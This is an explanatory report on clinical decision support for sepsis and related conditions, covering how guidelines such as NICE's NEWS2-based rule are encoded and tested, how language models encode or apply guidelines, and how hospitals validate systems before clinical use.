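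Current standards focus more on access to data. HL7, an international standards body for health data, maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common format for records. In FHIR, a pulse reading has a standard code, a value, a unit and a time, whichever company built the record system. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses conditions on those data. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024) combines CQL with a description of when each rule applies and what action it proposes. A related standard, CDS Hooks, lets a record system call the rule at a particular moment, such as when a doctor opens a chart.

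HL7's method moves a guideline through four levels: narrative text, a semi-structured form such as a decision table, structured code that hospitals can share, and a version that runs in one hospital's system. Clinicians can understand a decision table, so they can settle most disputes before anyone writes code.

Encoding a guideline still takes a lot of work, even with these standards. *PathWISE* (2026) cites a project called CAREPATH, in which clinical experts had to help write 296 rules, and notes that CQL cannot express everything in a typical guideline. Researchers have also not settled on one approach. Hoang (2026), in *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, reviewed 24 studies that encoded guidelines or care pathways, or measured whether care followed them. Seven used ontologies (formal maps of concepts and their relationships), six used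 a business process notation, four used FHIR, and two used PROforma. Few of the encodings took account of a patient's other illnesses or a clinician's reasons for departing from the guideline.

### The NICE rule in pseudo-code

NEWS2 gives up to three points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and two more if the patient is receiving oxygen, for a maximum of 20. The pseudo-code below, which a clinician can read, is one reasonable encoding of the NICE rule.

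```
RUN when staff save observations or record a suspected infection

IF age is under 16, or patient is pregnant or recently pregnant
    STOP (another guideline applies)
IF setting is not an acute hospital, acute mental health unit
   or ambulance
    STOP (NICE uses other criteria)

infection = YES if a clinician has recorded a suspected or
                confirmed infection that is still active,
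                or ordered a blood culture in the past 24 hours
            UNKNOWN otherwise

FOR each of the seven NEWS2 items
    use the newest accepted reading from the past 60 minutes
    if there is none, mark the item MISSING

lowest  = total if every missing item scores 0
highest = total if every missing item scores its maximum

IF infection = YES and lowest is 7 or more
    show "Score suggests high risk from sepsis: assess urgently"
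ELSE IF infection = YES and highest is 7 or more
    ask the nurse for the missing readings
ELSE IF infection = UNKNOWN and lowest is 7 or more
    ask a clinician whether the patient may have an infection

IF infection = YES, lowest is below 7 and any item scores 3
    request a high-priority clinical review
```

NICE specified the threshold of 7, the age limit, the settings and the review for a single item that scores 3, but whoever encoded the guideline chose nearly everything else.

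**Suspected infection.** Researchers identify suspected infection in old records by looking for a culture and a course of antibiotics. That method doesn't suit this rule, which is meant to prompt a doctor to consider antibiotics, because an antibiotic order would trigger it only after the doctor had decided. A blood culture order comes sooner, but relying on it would still miss patients whose doctors have not thought of infection. The pseudo-code therefore treats suspicion as "unknown" when the record shows no sign of it, and refers the question to a clinician if the score is high.

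The first hint of infection is often a phrase in a doctor's notes, such as "?chest source". In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026) extended a CQL engine so that a rule can send a language model a yes-or-no question about free text. In a feasibility test, one model was correct 72% of the time and another 93%. Using notes this way would find more suspected infections, but the rule's accuracy would depend on which language model the hospital had installed.

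The software needs a limit on how old a reading can be before it counts as missing. NICE sets intervals for recalculating the score: every 30 minutes at high risk, every hour at moderate risk, and every four to six hours at low risk. An encoder cannot simply reuse these as age limits, because the limit would then depend on the risk level the rule is meant to calculate. The pseudo-code uses 60 minutes for everyone. Suppose a doctor records suspected pneumonia three hours after the last round of observations. All seven items then count as missing, the highest possible total is 20, and the software prompts the nurse to take a new set. With a six-hour limit, it would have used the old readings to produce a score at once. The shorter limit gives a more current score but makes more work for nurses.

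A program that counts a missing reading as normal can understate a patient's risk. For example, an alert patient on oxygen has a breathing rate of 22, a saturation of 95%, a systolic pressure of 118 and a pulse of 96. These findings score 6 points in total, but nobody has taken a temperature. A temperature of 37.0°C would leave the total at 6, while 39.4°C would raise it to 8. If the temperature is 39.4°C but the program counts it as normal, it reports a moderate risk, and antibiotics may wait for up to three hours when they were due within one. The pseudo-code instead calculates a range of 6 to 9 and prompts for the temperature.

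Formal languages have their own defaults for missing data, and an encoder can pick one by accident. In CQL, adding seven values with plus signs gives an unknown total if one is missing, and a rule with an unknown condition does not fire. CQL's Sum function instead skips the missing value and returns 6. Two encoders could therefore write rules that look equivalent but behave differently for this patient.

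NEWS2 has a separate saturation scale for patients whose lung disease makes them retain carbon dioxide, because too much oxygen can harm them. A saturation of 97% on oxygen scores 0 on the usual scale and 3 on the separate one. A clinician has to decide which scale applies, and the rule has to specify where the record stores that decision. If a hospital records it only in free text, the software will probably use the wrong scale for these patients.

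HL7's *Methodology* advises teams to keep such decisions, and the reasons for them, with the finished code. It also suggests turning some of these decisions into settings that each hospital can adjust. Two hospitals that both say they use the NICE rule could then set different age limits and alert staff about different patients.

### Checking an encoding

Clinicians usually review the rules first. They rarely read code, so the encoder shows them each recommendation beside a plain-language version of the rule. They can then spot a wrong threshold or a missing condition. They are less likely to notice how two rules interact, because they tend to read the rules one at a time.

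The next step is to write test cases. An earlier draft of HL7's method sets a low minimum of one case in which a rule should fire and one in which it should not. If an encoder types "more than 7" by mistake, the rule will still give the expected results for test patients with scores of 9 and 3. A better set includes scores of 6 and 7, patients aged 15 and 16, a reading 61 minutes old, and women who gave birth 27 and 29 days ago.

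A program can test a rule this small on every possible case. The seven NEWS2 items can produce at most 4,096 combinations of points, or 28,125 if each item can also be missing. Infection has two possible values, which doubles the total to 56,250 cases, and a laptop can check them all in seconds.

Such a check reveals a gap in the pseudo-code above. Suppose the patient with 6 points and no temperature reading also has no suspected infection on record. The software does not ask about infection, because the lowest possible total is below 7. It does not request the temperature either, because it requests missing readings only when infection is already suspected. If the patient's temperature is actually 39.4°C, the true score is 8, but the software sends no message. The encoder could fix this by making the software request missing readings whenever the highest possible total reaches 7, though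 nurses would then receive more requests.

Automatic checks can also find contradictions, where two rules give incompatible results. Under one NICE recommendation, a patient with a score of 5 and a lactate of 2.6 is at moderate risk; under another, staff should treat the patient as if the risk were high. A clinician can follow both, but a program that stores a single risk level must keep one and discard the other, and that choice determines whether it schedules the next score in an hour or in 30 minutes. Storing the risk level separately from the level of treatment avoids that conflict, but someone still has to decide which of the two determines the schedule. Conflicts between separate guidelines need other methods.

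Trying every combination does not work for a guideline that extends over days, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. It also cannot detect when a rule fails to start. The pseudo-code runs only when staff enter something, so it does nothing if nobody takes a patient's observations for ten hours. Formal verification can address both problems. The encoder writes a mathematical model of the guideline, including time, and states a property the guideline should have, such as "every patient with a score of 7 or more receives a review within an hour". Software called a model checker searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property, while a theorem prover helps to build a proof that none exists.

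The best-known attempt to formally verify clinical guidelines is Protocure, a European project of the 2000s. Its researchers encoded guidelines on jaundice in newborns and on type 2 diabetes in the Asbru language, then translated them for a theorem prover. They found ambiguous and incomplete passages and showed that properties of real guidelines could be proved. The work required specialist skills that few hospitals have, and formal verification is still mostly confined to research. A proof covers only the properties that were stated, and it applies to the guideline only if the model matches it.

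An encoding can also match the guideline exactly and still be wrong, because guidelines contain mistakes. Knauer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, used two language models, Gemini and GPT, to audit 28 recently updated cancer guidelines from Onkopedia, a German-language collection. They found a median of 16.5 language errors per document, mostly in grammar but also in the spelling of drug protocols and diseases. More seriously, some scoring formulas were wrong. An error in the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia, could place a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and change the first treatment. Software that ran the printed formula would repeat the error for every patient. Developers can catch this kind of mistake by recalculating published worked examples, but not by comparing the code with the guideline.

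### Language models as encoders

Because hand encoding takes so much expert time, several groups have used language models to do it. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the diagnosis and staging sections of NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer. In three stages, the model listed the medical terms in the text, defined the relationships between them (such as "have" for a symptom and "offer" for a scan), and wrote rules in a logic programming language. The prompt for each stage included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic guideline. Without examples, the model failed to produce valid code.

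Three clinicians compared each rule with the original recommendation. For lung cancer, they rated an average of 54.8% of the translations as completely correct. When the model skipped the first two stages and wrote the rules directly, the average was 58.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. The staged method left fewer recommendations untranslated, so the researchers prefer it, because a reviewer can correct a flawed rule more easily than notice a missing one. Results were better for pancreatic cancer, as expected given where the examples came from.

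The model's most common error was leaving information out. It wrote one rule recommending "surveillance" without naming the disease, and dropped "urgent" from other recommendations. The review form described translations with missing information as "incomplete translation but still clinically effective". That is generous for a rule that no longer says a scan is urgent. The model rarely invented content. In the pancreatic rules, the clinicians found one case, where the model specified a specialised CT scan but the guideline asked for an ordinary one.

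The model also lost the order of events. NICE recommends a CT scan before doctors drain a blocked bile duct, but the model repeatedly failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. This weakness would probably matter more for a sepsis guideline with many one-hour limits than for a cancer guideline. The model often produced no rule from statements about how to organise health services, and most of those statements probably should not become rules.

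Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 written patient cases. On average, 89.4% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 76.6% of those it should have made. Seven of the 18 recommendations it missed were the same one, which it missed in every patient who needed it. The researchers blame most of the errors on the language model that extracted facts from the case descriptions, which left facts out or added extra ones. The logic language makes the omissions worse because it treats any fact absent from the program as false. About a third of the rules never fired in any of the 20 cases, so they remain untested.

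Newer models may make fewer mistakes. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the code for three sets of guideline rules. The researchers checked the drafts with structural audits, example tests and their own reading, and froze the rules before the evaluation. They caution that these checks are not independent clinical validation. Their lung cancer rules sort patients into nine groups, and the last rule puts everyone without distant spread who fits no other group into the group suitable for surgery. This gives every patient a group, but a patient whose record lacks an important finding could be classed as suitable for surgery by default.

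A hospital could skip encoding the guideline and ask a language model to apply the written version to each patient. Lu and colleagues compared the two approaches by having each choose a lung cancer group from the same patient data. The fixed rules chose the group implied by the treating clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a small language model using the best prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Larger models might narrow the difference, but fixed rules also always give the same result for the same input, so they will keep passing a test they have passed until someone changes the code.

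*Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) presents a method aimed at the errors described above. It first collects every definition in a guideline. A language model then converts each section into part of a decision graph, using the relevant definitions. When the model merges the parts, it keeps different thresholds separate, and it rewrites the rules that each exception affects. For the NICE guideline, this might connect the sentence about a score of 7 with the exceptions many pages away.

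Language models also omit details when they only rewrite a guideline in simpler words. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, which tested the older GPT-4, omissions made up most of the unintended changes. A clinician reading a fluent rule has no obvious sign that a word such as "urgent" is missing, so reviewers need to check that every condition in the guideline appears in the rules, as well as checking each rule against the guideline.

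Knauer and colleagues found the models more useful for critique than for writing, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE could use failed translations to find vague recommendations before publication. This fits the process Michaels describes, in which clinicians and programmers write the text and the code together and test both before release. In that process, the committee that chose a NEWS2 score of 7 would also have to decide what counts as a suspected infection.

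## How findings and guidelines are combined into a suggested diagnosis

There are four common ways to turn a patient's findings into a suggestion: encoded rules (like the one for NICE's sepsis guideline), additive scores, learned models, and language models that receive the guideline as text. Hospitals often combine these methods.

| Method | Inputs | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
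| Rule matching | Findings the software can test, such as "temperature above 38°C" or "pressure falling for two hours" | Checks each condition and joins the results with AND, OR and NOT | A named condition, a prompt or nothing | A false reading counts as much as a true one, and a case the encoder did not foresee gets no output |
| Additive score | A fixed set of measurements | Converts each measurement to points and adds them | A number and a risk band | A tiny change at a boundary moves the patient to another band |
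| Learned model | Many values from the record | Combines them with weights or probabilities fitted to past patients | A risk score for one condition | Poor results for patients or values that were rare in the training data |
| Language model with a guideline | The guideline and the patient's data, both as text | Generates an answer piece by piece, sometimes after searching the record or running code | A suggestion with a written explanation | A missed passage, a misread value or a misapplied rule, described in fluent prose |

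### One patient scored with NEWS2

Suppose a ward patient with suspected pneumonia is alert and breathing ordinary air. A nurse has recorded the values below. The points come from the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Value | Range on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | 92–93% | 2 |
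| Air or oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mm Hg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 112 a minute | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.8°C | 36.1–38.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) puts a total of 7 or more in the high-risk band, which calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team that includes staff with critical care skills. Because a clinician already suspects an infection, software running the NICE rule can also suggest a high risk from sepsis. The score alone could not identify sepsis, since a blood clot in the lungs could produce the same seven points.

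Suppose that a loose probe caused the 93% reading and the true saturation is 96%. That item then scores 0, the total falls to 5 and the risk becomes moderate. At moderate risk, NICE allows a clinician to defer antibiotics for up to three hours while looking for a more specific diagnosis. The Royal College of Physicians recommends observations at least every hour for a score of 5 or 6, but considers continuous monitoring essential at 7. Because of the loose probe, staff could therefore call an emergency team and rush to give antibiotics that the patient may not need.

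A much smaller error would also have changed the band. A saturation of 94% would score one point and bring the total to 6, as would a pulse of 110 instead of 112. Yet pulses of 111 and 130 both score two points. The scoring is this coarse so that a nurse can add it up by hand.

NICE warns that difficulty in measuring saturation may itself be a sign of poor circulation from shock, so software that discards readings with a weak signal could miss that sign. If the program instead marks the value as missing, it can follow the pseudo-code for the NICE rule, which has it report a range of 5 to 8 and prompt the nurse for a new reading.

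Other published tools give different results for this patient. The fast pulse and fast breathing meet two of the SIRS criteria, which triggers a sepsis rule based on those criteria. The qSOFA score is only 1, for the breathing rate, which is below its threshold. Neither tool uses oxygen saturation, so the loose probe doesn't affect either result.

Some additive scores also produce a probability. SAPS-II, a score for intensive-care patients, converts its total into a risk of death in hospital:

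risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)), where L = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

A SAPS-II score of 40 corresponds to about a 25% risk of dying in hospital. The developers of SAPS-II fitted these numbers to the records of past patients, so it is a simple learned model.

### Treating a reading as evidence

Rules and additive scores usually either accept a reading or reject it. Some learned models can instead weigh how likely it is to be true. One example is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between variables that influence one another, such as from "probe loose" to "saturation reading". Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any full set of values is the product of the entries from these tables:

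P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

Suppose that among 100 patients like the one above, eight have a true saturation of 93%, and four have a normal saturation but a loose probe that shows 93%. One in three readings of 93% is then false. Suppose also that the oximeter reports a weak signal for three-quarters of loose probes and a tenth of well-placed ones. A weak signal would then accompany three of the four false readings but, on average, only 0.8 of the eight true ones, so the network raises the probability that a weak-signal reading is false to 79%. The network can include this probability in its estimate of the patient's risk, whereas NEWS2 scores the reading as either two points or none.

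*Clinical Decision Support with Guidelines and Bayesian Networks* (Nee and Hein, 2010) compares the two approaches on data from an exercise bike for people recovering at home from a heart attack. The first version used threshold rules, such as giving a red alert and stopping the session when systolic pressure exceeded 200. When four people tested it, at least 95% of the events it reported concerned the heart trace, although the supervising doctors found no major problems. Nee and Hein attribute most of these events to software misinterpreting the trace, which movement often distorted.

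They then trained a Bayesian network with 57 variables and tested it on held-out sessions. It cut false-positive reports by 78%, but its error rate rose sharply for values it had not seen before. The training data included only 29 blood pressure measurements, and if none was as high as 160/100, the network had no basis for responding to such a reading. The test was tiny, but the weakness matters for other learned models too, because dangerous values are often rare in training data. A threshold rule can respond to a pressure of 210 even if no earlier patient had a reading that high. Nee and Hein suggest adding the missing cases by hand, and a developer could also keep a few fixed limits alongside the learned model.

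### Systems that join monitoring data to guidelines

MobiGuide, a European research project, supported patients at home who had atrial fibrillation or diabetes in pregnancy. Wearable and portable sensors sent heart traces, blood pressure or blood glucose to a smartphone. A central server combined these data with the hospital record and the patient's own reports of symptoms, and ran the full guideline, which was written in the Asbru language. It sent the phone only the part that the patient currently needed. The phone could run that part on its own for weeks, until it detected a pattern, such as persistently high glucose, that called for a different part.

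For atrial fibrillation, the software used the two-episode rule mentioned earlier to reduce false alarms. Before recommending the patient's emergency pill, it checked that they were eligible and that it had not recommended the pill in the past four hours. For diabetes, a woman whose condition was under control could measure her glucose on only two days a week. If her levels rose, the system returned her to daily measurement and could advise her doctor to start insulin.

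Ten patients with atrial fibrillation in Italy and 20 pregnant women in Spain used MobiGuide for three to nine months. Compliance with the measurement schedule was 99% among the women and 75% among the Italian patients. The women also had lower blood pressure than an earlier group of patients, but other differences between the groups, rather than the software, may explain this. Doctors who looked at the stored heart traces of two Italian patients found that they had other rhythm disorders instead of atrial fibrillation, and changed their long-standing diagnoses. The system had been applying the atrial fibrillation guideline to both patients.

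The second system checks whether hospital staff have followed a recommendation. Lichtner, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*, built it for COVID-19 care at the Charité hospital in Berlin and released the code. It has four modules:

- The guideline module supplies each recommendation in a format based on FHIR.
- The data module converts records from the hospital's own systems into a common form.
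- An evaluator turns the recommendation into rules and runs them on the data.
- The display shows which patients the recommendation applies to and which of them have received the treatment.

Clinicians can also open the raw data behind each result. The intensive-care doctors who helped design the system asked for this because records contain errors.

Because the guideline is separate from the program that evaluates it, a medical society can change a recommendation without anyone rewriting the program, as long as the new version uses concepts the program already supports. Fast updates can confuse staff, since treatment that followed the guideline yesterday may appear as a departure from it today.

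Lichtner and colleagues tested the system with one recommendation, to give the steroid dexamethasone to patients with severe or critical COVID-19. In the second wave of the pandemic, more than 70% of the patients covered by the recommendation received the treatment. The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to transfers, because many patients had received steroids at another hospital and the system, which had no access to those records, counted them as untreated. The test did not measure how often the system assessed individual patients correctly, and it covered only treatment advice. The system started with the fact that a patient had severe COVID-19, which diagnostic software would have to work out.

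CONSULT, a project at King's College London, combined sensor readings, health records and guidelines to help people manage their health after a stroke. *Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making* (Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program handles Jane, an invented 60-year-old with high blood pressure. Under NICE's blood pressure guideline, a calcium-channel blocker is an option for people over 55, or a thiazide if they cannot tolerate it. According to her record, Jane should not take a calcium-channel blocker, so the program recommends a thiazide. Her blood pressure averages 142/86 over a week, within the range for an amber alert, and the program explains the alert by filling in a sentence template.

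The rule for calcium-channel blockers assumes that a patient tolerates the drug unless the record lists an intolerance. If Jane's doctor had noted her intolerance only on paper, CONSULT would have recommended the drug.

*In the wild pilot usability assessment of a connected health system*, by Balatsoukas, Kokciyan and colleagues, reports a week-long trial of the system with six healthy volunteers. The volunteers could use it throughout but had trouble interpreting their data, especially the heart traces. They also could not see whether a sensor's readings had reached the app, so they could have mistaken old values for current ones. The pilot did not test whether the advice was right.

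### When two guidelines conflict

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many hospital patients have several. At the start of CONSULT, King's College London noted that there was no clear strategy for combining guidelines for such patients. Hoang's 2026 review still found that few encodings took other illnesses into account.

The simplest approach is to rank the guidelines in a fixed order, such as always following the sepsis guideline first. This is easy to check but can be wrong for a particular patient. For example, a patient with septic shock usually needs fluids quickly, but fluids may harm a patient with severe heart failure. The right amount for a patient with both depends on how severe each condition is.

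CONSULT uses formal argumentation instead. An argument consists of a conclusion and the facts and rules that support it, and it attacks another argument if the two conflict. The program accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects the arguments they defeat. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

A demonstration of CONSULT uses an invented patient, Bob, who is 66 and has had a stroke. He takes a thiazide for high blood pressure and ibuprofen for osteoarthritis, and his blood pressure is high after he takes ibuprofen during a flare-up. One way to encode the conflict is as follows.

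| Argument | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bob should take ibuprofen | It reduces his pain |
| B | Bob should not take ibuprofen | It can raise his blood pressure |
| C | B matters more than A | Preventing another stroke matters more than relieving pain |

A and B attack each other, so with only these two the program accepts neither and makes no recommendation. Argument C blocks A's attack on B, so the program accepts B and rejects A. If Bob gives the opposite preference, the two preferences attack each other and the program again accepts neither treatment. It then needs a further argument to decide, for example that a doctor's view takes priority when there is a risk of stroke. Kökciyan and colleagues call this metalevel argumentation because the program can reason about preferences and attacks as well as treatments.

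This method shows the disagreement and records what settled it. The medical judgement in C has to come from a person or another guideline, and someone also has to encode the conflict. Some researchers therefore describe each treatment by its effects, such as "raises blood pressure", so that software can search for treatments that work against each other. Kökciyan and colleagues mention one such project that was still in development.

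A second disease can also change what a measurement means. If the NEWS2 patient above had lung disease that called for the separate saturation scale, 93% on air would score 0 and the total would be 5. The loose probe gave the same total, but here the reading is correct and the lower score is appropriate. NICE also warns that drugs such as beta-blockers, which many heart patients take, can affect the heart's response to infection. If such a drug held the patient's pulse at 85, the pulse would score 0 and the total would again be 5. That total would understate how ill the patient is, because the infection would be just as serious. A program that only compares the recommendations of two guidelines would find neither problem.

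### Language models given a guideline and a patient's data

A language model can receive a guideline and a patient's data as text and write a suggestion, without anyone encoding the guideline first. It can make errors in retrieval (failing to obtain the right passage or fact), reading (taking the wrong value from the data) or reasoning (drawing the wrong conclusion from correct information). For the NEWS2 patient, a model could miss an old clinic letter that records the lung disease, copy the pulse from an earlier round of observations, or give a saturation of 93% one point instead of two. A test that marks only the final score cannot show which of these errors occurred.

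Models usually search a guideline for relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, which used German guidelines on strokes and related conditions, GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of questions correctly without the guidelines and 57.6% with them. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the right passage wasn't found. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that access to a German guideline on oral surgery cut the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%, but improved accuracy mainly in weaker models. Retrieval can also make answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) cites a study of antibiotic questions in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left a third about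 the same.

These tests used questions about guidelines, so they did not require a model to find facts in a patient's record. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that missed patient data deserve more attention than invented facts. A clinician can check an invented fact because it appears in the answer, but if the model never finds the letter about lung disease, nothing in the answer shows that it is missing.

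*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives some support to this view. Reviewers found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of 17 models. The most common errors were stopping the search too soon, settling on a diagnosis too early, and holding on to a first impression. Invented information was rare. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. The reviewers judged the models' written reasoning, which may not match how a model reached its answer.

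In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) gave models the intensive-care data of real patients and asked them to work through SOFA, SAPS-II and Sepsis-3 step by step. They tested reading by comparing the values in each answer with the patient's record. They tested reasoning separately, by checking whether each conclusion followed from the values the model had written down, even if those values were wrong. The table compares Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model given the rules and one worked example, with a smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on 15,000 examples.

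| Task | Qwen 3.6, prompted | Llama, trained on examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reading creatinine | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Reading mean arterial pressure | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Reading bilirubin | 28.9% | 99.9% |
| Adding up the SOFA total from its own organ scores | 80.0% | 100% |
| Giving the correct SOFA total for the patient | 44.1% | 97.9% |

SOFA requires the worst value in a 24-hour period, so a model has to search a list of readings for the lowest pressure or the highest bilirubin. The prompted model often failed at this. The program that marked the answers may have counted some as wrong because of their format, but the trained model's results show that language models can learn the task. For fixed rules, though, models should be compared with ordinary software, which finds the lowest number in a list correctly every time. Staniek and colleagues say they want models to learn exceptions from doctors'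 corrections, such as how to score a patient with long-standing kidney disease, rather than to replace a calculator. They had to simulate those corrections because no real ones were available.

A change over time can be harder to spot than a single extreme value. *ClinicalMC* (2026) tests models over several stages of a patient's care and lists missed small changes in laboratory results as one of its five categories of error. A rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 1.1 still scores 0 on SOFA but may be the first sign of kidney injury. Temporal abstraction could detect the rise and pass it to the model as a finding.

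Even the trained model did poorly when Staniek and colleagues asked it to predict which patients would meet the sepsis criteria over the next 24 hours. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.254. Adding a separate forecasting model raised the score to 0.309, with a sensitivity of 38.6%. XGBoost, a standard learned method that combines many decision trees, scored between 0.300 and 0.332 on the same task. Applying a guideline perfectly does not make an early warning accurate, because the guideline defines sepsis but contains little information about which patients will have organ failure the next day.

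Sepsis occurred in only 7.3% of these cases, so a program that always answered "no sepsis" would have been right 92.7% of the time, more often than any of the models. The results in *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) have a similar problem. Models monitored intensive-care patients by searching their records every four hours for two days. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose correctly between continuing to monitor and calling for more help at 76.2% of checkpoints. But calling for help was the correct choice at about 77% of checkpoints in the full test set, so a program that always called for help would have scored about as well.

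The models did worse on their lists of suspected conditions, which are more relevant to diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score for these lists, at 0.439. Claude made the right choice at all 13 checkpoints in 34.0% of stays. The models had to account for the fact that some findings in this test, such as sepsis, stayed active once they had appeared, while others, such as raised lactate, could resolve.

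Accuracy was also lower for concepts that depended on others. Claude correctly answered 58.4% of questions that needed only basic data, such as a vital sign, and 41.1% of questions about composite concepts such as SOFA or Sepsis-3. A Sepsis-3 question takes several steps, any of which can go wrong. A model that performed each of four steps with 90% accuracy would get all four right only 66% of the time if the errors were independent.

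The studies disagree about which type of error is most important. Roberts and colleagues expect retrieval to be the main limit, but in *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models working in an electronic health record, reasoning errors accounted for most failures in nearly all models. Typically, the model reached roughly the right conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify errors. If a model misses a kidney result and therefore omits a warning about a drug, one study could count this as a retrieval error and another as a reasoning error. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), models often recognised which guideline applied but followed it less consistently during a conversation.

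A hospital can reduce reading and reasoning errors by doing the calculations in ordinary code. Ossowski and colleagues had a language model write a small program for each clinical concept, tested each program on about 100 labelled cases, and let other models call the programs. Most models then made better monitoring decisions. In a separate test with a small Qwen model, accuracy on composite concepts rose from 26.3% to 34.1%. The researchers accepted a program if it was right in more than 90% of its test cases, so an accepted program could still be wrong for nearly one patient in ten. They warn that such errors could enter decision support unnoticed, and that each hospital would need to check the programs against its own records.

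## Testing accuracy before clinical use

Before a hospital shows a system's suggestions to clinicians, it needs to know how often the suggestions will be right for its own patients. Developers and hospitals usually test this in three stages: on stored records from the place where the developers built the system, on records from other places or periods, and on live data with the suggestions hidden from clinicians.

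The first stage is a retrospective test, in which developers fit a model to some patients' records and test it on other patients' records that they held back. Duke University in North Carolina used 80% of its records to fit a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch and kept the rest for checking and testing. Both sets of records came from the same hospital, with the same equipment and habits of ordering tests, so a good result is weak evidence of how well the model would work elsewhere.

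External validation, the second stage, tests the model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. It can show that a model depends on local habits, such as which patients get a lactate test. It usually still relies on stored records, which staff may have completed or corrected after the event.

In the third stage, silent running, the hospital connects the model to live data and saves its output without showing it to clinicians. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients. A wrong suggestion cannot harm anyone at this stage, and the model cannot influence the tests and treatments that researchers use to decide who had the disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends freezing the model first, then checking for missing data, delays and patients of a type the model was not built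 for. Randomised trials and studies of how clinicians respond come after silent running.

Silent running catches mistakes that tests on stored records miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford University's software for running models inside a record system, gives two examples: a wrongly connected data source, and a test group chosen using facts not yet known at the time. If researchers leave out everyone who went home within three days, for instance, their results do not apply to a patient on the first day, because nobody yet knows how long that patient will stay.

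Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much accuracy a model lost when it moved to live data. The model predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. Its AUROC was 0.778 on stored records from 2019–20. The researchers then ran it silently on live data for a year, and its AUROC was 0.767. To find the cause of the drop, they ran the model again on that second year's records once these had reached the research database, and the AUROC was 0.783. The drop therefore came from the live data feed and not from the change of year, even though the second year included much of the COVID-19 pandemic.

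These differences could be due to chance, but the researchers traced some of them to specific faults. Using stored medication histories instead of live ones raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. The live feed also failed on 10 of 356 days. Positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so there were about 38 flags for each correct one instead of 28.

No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found wide variation in how researchers run them. Some researchers reported only technical measures that would not help a clinician, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital told that a product has "passed a silent trial" therefore needs to ask what the trial measured.

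### Calculating positive predictive value

Positive predictive value depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients whom the system flags correctly. The bottom line adds those whom it flags wrongly. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that the current version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.83, and 4.1% of the hospital stays they analysed involved sepsis:

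PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.041) + (0.17 × 0.959)] = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

Out of 10,000 such stays, 410 would involve sepsis and the model would flag 246 of them. It would also flag about 1,630 of the 9,590 stays without sepsis, so only 13% of its flags would be correct.

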